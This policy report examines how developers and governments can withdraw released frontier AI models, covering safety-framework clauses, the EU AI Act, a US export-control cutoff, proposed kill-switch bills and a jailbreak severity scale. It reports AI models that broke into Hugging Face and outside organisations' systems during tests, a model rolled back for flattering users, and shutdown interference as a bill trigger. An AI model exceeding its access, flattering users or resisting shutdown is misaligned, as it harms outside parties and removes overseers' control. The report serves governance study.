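Events in August 2026 made both documents out of date. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the model.

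Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also said it needed a broader approach than the Preparedness Framework and would revise the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the announcement as a rewrite of the framework.

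A trigger based on testing also needs people to run the tests, and there was some doubt about who would. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team still existed.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating under the old framework, which was still in use. The company released the model that month anyway, so even its highest rating requires protections but does not prohibit release. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards stage by stage, from isolated test environments during research to protections against misuse after release, and included a section on incident response and disclosure.

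### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The clauses below are the ones METR recorded in December 2025. Anthropic replaced its quoted policy within three months, and other companies may have revised theirs as well.

Google DeepMind's framework, then in version 3.0, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without added protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind asks whether the risk is acceptable "for further development or deployment". Further deployment would presumably include keeping a released model in service, so a model could pass the test at launch and fail it later. But the company gives only examples of the conditions for acceptable risk. It also doesn't say what happens if a model fails, so the reader has to infer that the company would withdraw it.

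Meta promises not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and to stop developing one that would uniquely enable such an attack if Meta cannot reduce the risk. Both promises apply before release. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and it cannot enforce a decision to withdraw those models after release.

Microsoft's clause is the broadest of the five. If the company identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until its methods can address the risk. The clause is not limited to models awaiting launch, so it probably also covers models in service. It is also vague, because Microsoft decides what "sufficiently" means and the clause does not explain how a pause would work for customers. The emergency-retirement terms for Microsoft's cloud customers are more specific.

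Amazon retests a model after adding safeguards. If the model still exceeds a critical threshold and the safeguards are inadequate, for example because they cannot reliably stop malicious users from drawing out the dangerous ability, Amazon will not deploy it until it finds better safeguards. For deployed models, the company describes procedures for reporting incidents and fixing jailbreaks but does not mention removal.

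xAI uses numbers. Before deployment, a system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal test on biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model says things that contradict its own beliefs. An outsider can see at once whether a score passes. But a limit that lets a model be dishonest in nearly half the cases is not demanding, and a score from before launch may not reflect what users achieve with new jailbreaks afterwards. xAI's framework also lists a temporary shutdown among the steps that the company may take if a running system threatens to contribute to a catastrophe.

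| Policy | Trigger | Measure | Who decides | Models already released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | The model needs safeguards that Anthropic cannot apply at once | Interim measures, then removal and replacement; deletion of insecure weights | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Expressly covered |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None for removal | "Strongly consider pausing" | The same two; board and trust must also approve some Risk Reports | Regular Risk Reports, with no stated consequence |
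| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High or Critical ability without adequate safeguards | No launch; at Critical, a halt to development | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Halting rules address launches and training |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Excessive remaining risk, or an incident | No launch; containment of incidents | Response teams handle incidents | Monitoring and reassessment, no removal step |
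| Google DeepMind | A Critical Capability Level | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Not given in the clause | Arguably covered |
| Meta | High or critical risk | No release; at critical, a halt to development | Not given in the clause | Not covered by the clause |
| Microsoft | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Pause in development and deployment | Not given in the clause | Probably covered |
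| Amazon | A critical threshold that safeguards cannot contain | No launch until safeguards improve | Not given in the clause | Incident response only |
| xAI | Failing scores on set tests | No launch | Not given in the clause | Possible temporary shutdown |

None of the clauses sets a deadline. Microsoft's clause and the old Anthropic one come closest to covering a released model, but in both, the company alone decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and so whether it has to act.

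Outside assessments can mislead readers who look only at the totals. METR records whether each framework contains a given element, not how good that element is, so Anthropic's sequence of interim measures, removal and replacement counts the same as xAI's pass mark on a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment, is more useful here because it looked at how firmly each company committed itself, and it marked xAI down for phrases such as "may". By that standard, Anthropic's current wording on pausing should do no better than xAI's, although Anthropic says far more about its reasoning.

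### Whether any developer has used such a clause

No developer has publicly attributed the removal of a released model to one of these clauses, and the best-known withdrawals fall outside them. Microsoft shut down Tay seven years before the first framework existed. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users, which is not among the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement). Anthropic had already deleted its removal clause when it suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

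The closest case is OpenAI's pause in August 2026, though it concerned an unreleased model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described it as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety, and noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold.

The pause only partly matched the rule. Read strictly, the rule required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra. Training and tests that met those rules could continue, while many other tasks stayed on hold until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI said it paused to take the time needed to meet its own standards after the break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra. It did not cite the halting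 rule, so it may have been following its framework or may have done much the same without one.

Anthropic's behaviour that autumn makes it harder to credit the written rule. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on November 30 the company postponed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Nine months earlier, it had abandoned its general promise to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he now wanted developers to slow down and proposed legislation to that effect.

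A company bound by a rule and a company free to use its own discretion both slowed down within four months of each other. Outside pressure may explain some of this. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, and that its shares jumped on news of the delay. Neither company's delay interrupted a service that customers depended on, and investors might react differently to the withdrawal of a model that was already earning money.

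Anthropic could have used its old clause even though there is no public example of it doing so. Under version 2.2, the first response to a shortfall was an interim measure, and the company had to describe its plan only to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It could have made a filter more sensitive or quietly sent questions about pathogens to a weaker model, and its customers would have had no reason to connect the change with a capability threshold.

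## Establishing when governments can order a withdrawal

Safety frameworks leave the decision to withdraw a model with its developer, but governments can sometimes force a withdrawal. European Union law expressly provides for withdrawing a general-purpose model, though the European Commission, which enforces the law, has not publicly used that power. The United States has no such law, yet in June 2026 its government made Anthropic cut off two models. Privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea have also restricted chatbots in their own countries, for reasons largely unrelated to how dangerous the models were.

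### The EU's power over general-purpose models

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, takes the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from product safety. Article 3 defines a withdrawal as any measure meant to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after other organisations have begun using it. For a hosted model, a withdrawal would roughly mean closing it to new customers, and a recall would mean switching it off for existing ones. Both definitions cover AI systems, such as chatbots, so the Commission would have to adapt them to the models inside those systems.

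The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products. Under *Article 88*, it assigns enforcement to its AI Office, and national regulators may ask the Commission to act. Those regulators can order an AI system off their market if it presents a risk, but they cannot use the Commission's powers over the underlying model.

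Article 93 allows the European Commission to request a withdrawal. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it may make three kinds of request to a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may ask the provider to meet its ordinary duties, such as keeping technical documentation. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

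The text requires an evaluation only for the request for risk-reducing measures, so withdrawal, the harshest request, has fewer written conditions than a milder one. A provider asked to withdraw a model without an evaluation would surely call the request disproportionate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page reproduces a recital from the Act's explanatory preamble that describes withdrawal as a way to enforce providers' obligations. That wording would help a provider argue that the Commission must first identify a breach.

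A provider that ignores a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2, 2026, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. But the Act does not give officials themselves a way to switch off the provider's servers.

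### From a request for information to an order

The Commission would normally go through several stages before using Article 93. It first asks the provider for documents and information. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office may then open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, so the model may stay in service with better safeguards.

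*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission conducts evaluations and imposes fines. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and this access may match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. It can also make the provider turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, since a company that could watch the tests might prepare for them. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

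That timetable is too slow for a model that is already causing harm, so the regulation adds a faster route. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must find, on first examination, that the provider has broken the Act. It could not use this power against a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule.

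The provision on interim measures sets no time limit for such an order. A provider could also argue that legislators never gave the Commission the power to issue one. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the Act that let it write procedures for evaluations and fines, and Article 93 does not mention interim orders. The regulation entered into force only on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, so no court has had reason to consider the point.

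For now, the Commission mostly cannot act against older models. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that enforcement starts in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. The Commission can therefore act against newer models a year earlier, even if their safeguards are stronger.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's general duties give little guidance on when a provider should withdraw a model on its own initiative. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show compliance, is more specific. Under its chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to decide in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept. They may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, signatories commit to hold back, restrict, withdraw or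 recall the model "as necessary". They must then add safeguards and assess the risks again before proceeding.

The Code's commitment is broader than most of the halting clauses in developers' own frameworks because it expressly covers models already on the market. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Anthropic removed its own de-deployment clause in February 2026, but it had already accepted a similar commitment in Europe by signing the Code. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code gives no deadline for a withdrawal. However, the Commission can challenge a company's judgement by evaluating the model, which nobody outside the company could do under a purely voluntary framework.

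### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers is at an early stage. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The requests concern two incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

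By December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission has not announced an evaluation of either company's models or a request to withdraw one.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so the company could argue that the exemption applies. However, under the Act, providers of the most capable models are expected to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and the victims in these incidents were outside the laboratory. Even if the Commission establishes that the Act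 applies, it can hardly order a company to withdraw a model that was never on the market. A fine or binding commitments on testing would be a more natural outcome.

### Export controls as a means of withdrawal

The US government has used export controls, a kind of law much older than AI regulation. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a report that somebody had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

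The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require companies to get licences to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. BIS usually lists the controlled items in published rules, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

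The letter to Anthropic therefore covered foreigners inside and outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order formally restricted only foreigners, but it had the effect of a worldwide suspension.

Whether the order was lawful depends on what Anthropic was allegedly exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities, including the model's weights and particular answers. The weights fit the regulations best, since they are the technology itself, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. A control on the weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to repair the fault. Particular answers might count as exports if, for example, they contain information necessary to build a regulated cyberweapon.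 To justify cutting off every foreign user on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, a claim the company disputed.

The third possibility is that using the model is itself an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this "a considerable stretch". A deemed export requires the release of technology, and BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

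The government could reply that access to a model resembles a transfer of technology, because enough answers can reveal what the model can do. A competitor can ask a model enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every conversation with a model one.

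The provisions Commerce cited were also an awkward fit. One concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the letter covered citizens of every foreign country, including allies. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It is closer to the government's concern but still requires an export.

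The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on June 23. Because Anthropic later restored access, the court may never rule on the order's legal basis, and the government could invoke it again. A company that receives such a letter will probably comply first and litigate afterwards, because the penalties for violating export law are severe.

### The executive order of June 2026

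Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. The order told agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary arrangement for early government access to the strongest models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that participating companies would give the government 30 days to examine a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order left it to the agencies to define which models were covered.

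The executive order did not authorise anyone to withdraw a model, and it disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, notes that the order gave Commerce only a consultative role, yet Commerce acted against Anthropic using its separate export powers. An executive order cannot create powers that Congress has not granted, and mandatory licensing would have needed a statutory basis, according to an analysis on the national security site Just Security.

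Critics argue that the threat of another letter has made the voluntary arrangement compulsory in practice. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner points to OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a general launch. Conner argues that the president took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress, but he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

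The government finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, lists what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether companies may also share models with foreign governments. Without that information, a developer cannot tell what would lead the government to act against a released model.

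The US government has also tried to prevent some withdrawals. A national security memorandum that Trump signed on June 5 told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week later the government made Anthropic cut off allied governments in this way, some of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Under such a contract, a developer that found a dangerous fault in a model might have to ask permission before shutting it down for military users.

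### California's SB 53 and SB 1047

California considered requiring a shutdown capability and then adopted a law that relies on disclosure. Senate Bill 1047, which legislators passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to have, before training began, the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". They would have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and consider how it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so a company that had published its weights would not have had to shut down copies run by others. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

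Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and computing power, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models went unregulated.

A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and issue a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down or allow officials to order a withdrawal.

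SB 53 could still lead to a withdrawal indirectly. If a company's published framework promised to remove a model under certain conditions, the company could be penalized for failing to do so. A clear promise is therefore more valuable to the public but riskier for the company, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer wording such as "may" and "strongly consider". SB 1047 would have imposed the same minimum on every covered developer, so no company could have avoided it by wording its framework carefully.

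### Privacy law in Italy and South Korea, and China's licensing approach

European privacy law lets regulators stop a company from processing personal data, which a chatbot must do to answer users. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no adequate legal basis for training on that data, gave inaccurate information about individuals and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

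In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer wholly insufficient and immediately restricted their processing of Italian users' data. Italy could act alone in both cases because neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek had a main office in the EU at the time. When a company has one, the authority in that country normally takes the lead, so other national authorities would now find it harder to issue such an order against OpenAI, which has since made Ireland its European base.

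In February 2025, South Korea's privacy commission had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app, but people who already had it could keep using it. In EU terms, this resembled a withdrawal without a recall. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices.

These cases show that a regulator can get a chatbot blocked within days if the company cooperates. But the test is unrelated to most of the dangers that safety frameworks address. A model that could help design a pathogen would pass if its operator handled personal data correctly, and OpenAI got ChatGPT back into Italy without reducing that kind of danger in the model. A data order against DeepSeek's app also couldn't stop people from running DeepSeek's published weights on their own machines.

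China regulates AI services more directly. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies whose publicly available services could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that finds its model producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model by further training or other means, and report to the authorities. Officials can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. This statutory power is clear, but it also enforces political censorship, since the prohibited content includes material the state considers subversive.

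### Proposals for an American recall power

Two bills introduced in the House in July 2026 would replace improvised orders with a defined procedure. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office and the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
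| Trigger | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk (a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination) | An incident that has already happened, such as interference with a shutdown, loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| What the order can cover | Development, deployment and internal use | Proportionate action, from suspending accounts to a full shutdown |
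| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, renewable only on a fresh finding | No fixed limit |
| Challenge | Expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then the courts | Request for reconsideration within 48 hours, which does not pause the order; if the Secretary does not answer in five days, the request fails; then an appeals court |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

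The AI Kill Switch Act would also require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model, as SB 1047 would have done. It would direct officials to consider graduated measures, including slowing the service, limiting particular abilities and moving dependent operations to a backup. After an order, the developer would have to preserve the weights and records, warn affected users where practicable, and submit to an audit to confirm its compliance.

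Neither bill would have clearly supported the June order. The Fable 5 jailbreak was not among the kinds of incident the AI Kill Switch Act lists. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have had to explain in writing why the jailbreak amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk. Federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only through the FRONTIER Act, which should stop them from using an export letter to avoid the hearing.

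The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, though the government could argue that the test ended when the models escaped. It also covers only companies that make the technology available to others, and OpenAI had not released those models. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so it would deal with such a case much better.

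Supporters of the bill, including the office of its sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, point out that no law guarantees that a developer can shut down a model that causes serious harm. A statutory rule would also address Anthropic's main reason for abandoning its own commitments, because competitors would face the same order in the same circumstances. Two days before the Commerce letter arrived, Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous models, with third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June decision for lacking formal tests and agreed thresholds, and Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should provide standards and a defined process.

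Opponents worry most about who would hold the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration, which was already in court with Anthropic over a separate Pentagon dispute, would decide when to use the kill switch. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, the scholar Stout warns that officials could use a security review to pressure developers over lawful content or delay tools that defenders need. He also argues that models get better at finding software flaws gradually, so reviewing each release would mainly favour the largest companies. That is a fair objection to examining every model before launch, but it has less force against an emergency power that officials could use only after a serious incident or a specific finding.

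Withdrawal orders also face a constitutional objection. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as protected speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to providing such protections than the AI Kill Switch Act, because it sets short time limits and puts the burden of proof on the government. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an official could defeat a company's first appeal by not answering it.

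The case for a statutory power is strong, mainly because the US government has shown that it will act without one. If Congress does not legislate, officials can still use export letters, which they can write in secret and without a published standard. A narrow power with deadlines and quick access to a court would constrain them more than the present law does. It would still let the US government cut off foreign users, a concern in France, where the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said after the June order that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". A statute also could not retrieve model weights that had already been published.

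Congress has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows the bill still in committee after its introduction on July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce them. The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, so California would have to give up a law already in force in exchange for a federal power to stop a model.

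## Choosing between a fix, a restriction and removal

Developers and governments must decide whether a particular fault justifies withdrawing a model. In June 2026 they had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. The Commerce Department treated a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 as grounds for cutting off every foreign user, whereas Anthropic considered it minor. On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed four criteria for scoring jailbreak severity, so that companies and officials could discuss future cases in the same terms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to draft them.

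### Anthropic's four criteria

Capability gain measures how much a successful jailbreak helps an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of attack code and other AI models. The score is high if the model's output would speed up an expert's work. It falls if many of the outputs are wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the ones that work.

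Breadth is the number of targets and tasks a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Many attacks take several steps, and a broad jailbreak is more likely to help with all of them.

Ease of weaponization depends on how much work it takes to go from learning the technique to running an attack with it. The relevant skill is prompting language models, not hacking. A jailbreak that succeeds with a single prompt scores high, and one that needs many retries scores low.

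Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It is highest for a jailbreak that is already public, and low for one that took months of specialist work to find or that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential.

A fuller draft that Anthropic released soon afterwards adds the four scores and converts the total into a level on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and assign CJS-0. Otherwise, they may raise the level set by the total but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, cannot be fixed soon, or is much worse in combination with another open finding.

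Adding the scores is questionable, because a jailbreak does harm only if attackers can both get it and gain something from it, which suggests multiplying. With addition, a technique that barely helps anyone could still score fairly high if it is broad, easy and public. The rule about zero capability gain removes only the most extreme cases.

### Two invented reports

Suppose a user posts on a forum that the model will explain a certain flaw in an old web server to anyone who claims to be teaching a class. The trick takes one prompt and anybody can read about it, so it scores high on ease and discoverability. But free scanners have found this flaw for years, so the capability gain is zero and the report is rated CJS-0. The developer might adjust a classifier at the next routine update, but withdrawing the model would be a gross overreaction.

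Suppose a security firm spends four months finding a passage of text that makes the model write working exploits for many kinds of software, then reports it to the developer in confidence. The exploits save an expert days of work, and anyone who has the passage can paste it in. Capability gain, breadth and ease are all near the top of the scale. Discoverability is zero because the firm has kept the passage secret, so the developer can probably leave the model running while engineers work on a repair.

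If somebody at the firm leaks the passage, discoverability goes from the bottom of the scale to the top within an hour, although the model has not changed. The developer should therefore decide, on the day the report arrives, how it would respond to a leak. If a repair will take two weeks, it may have to respond with a suspension.

The scale is little help with that decision because Anthropic has not specified a level at which it would suspend a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

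### What became of the proposal

By September, Anthropic was using the new vocabulary in its safety reports. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the company found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, uses almost the same words.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, November 10, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's criteria, so the idea has spread from one company to an industry body, but it is still a proposal.

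The Forum's system follows the pattern of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in CVSS and two other systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. SSVC takes a security team through questions to a decision, such as whether to repair a flaw at once or at the next scheduled update. Anthropic's scale combines severity with some of what EPSS measures. A developer deciding whether to suspend a model needs something closer to SSVC.

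The score also depends on who assigns it. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that reports jailbreaks to developers and tests many of their models before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave writes that developers listen to these reports but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. A common scale would give researchers better grounds for objecting to a low score, but the developer would still assign it.

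### Faults the criteria miss

Anthropic's criteria assume an attacker who wants something from the model, but many harmful conversations involve no attacker. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes users who ask for something harmful, such as instructions for hurting themselves, from users who ask an innocent question with a risky answer, such as the right dose of a drug. A chatbot that encourages a user's suicidal thoughts gives no one a new ability to attack anything, so an assessor who applied the jailbreak scale mechanically would rate a potentially fatal fault as informational. Anthropic separately tests how its models handle mental health, but the severity scale does not use the results.

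The criteria also do not cover agents that act without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models got into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Nobody had jailbroken them. OpenAI's models likewise had no instruction to target Hugging Face when they broke into it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Withdrawal would not have been the remedy in either case, because the faults appeared in internal tests with the usual safeguards off or reduced. But a customer's agent could misjudge what it is allowed to do in the same way, and the jailbreak scale could not be used to rate that danger.

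*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. These categories would cover AI agents acting on their own, but apparently not harm to mental health. Because the proposal would rate whole models, officials would still need a way to judge a single fault in a model already in use.

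### A worked comparison

For any fault, a developer can estimate how much harm would remain after each response. In an invented case, a popular chatbot has begun to give wrong doses for several common medicines, causing 40 serious harms a week. If the developer removes the model, people will turn to other chatbots, some of which make similar mistakes, and 15 harms a week will continue. A fix will take engineers three days to prepare and will then cut the harms to 4 a week.

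Keeping the model running for the three days until the fix is ready leads to 40 × 3/7 + 4 × 4/7, or about 19, serious harms in the first week. Removing it permanently leads to 15. Suspending it for those three days and restoring it with the fix leads to 15 × 3/7 + 4 × 4/7, or about 9.

Whether fixing in place or permanent removal causes less harm depends on how far ahead the developer looks. After three days, the running model has caused about 17 harms, against 6 under removal. From then on, the repaired model causes 11 fewer harms a week than the substitutes do, so fixing in place overtakes removal after about ten days in total. Suspension causes less harm than either over any longer period.

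The developer could also restrict the model by blocking all questions about medicines while engineers work on the fix. Suppose the block catches 80% of the dangerous questions, so that eight harms a week continue on the model. The block turns away the questions behind the other 32 weekly harms. If the same share of these questions goes wrong elsewhere as under removal (15 in 40), that adds 12 harms a week. The first week would then bring about 11 harms, two more than suspension, but people who use the chatbot for other purposes would keep access to it.

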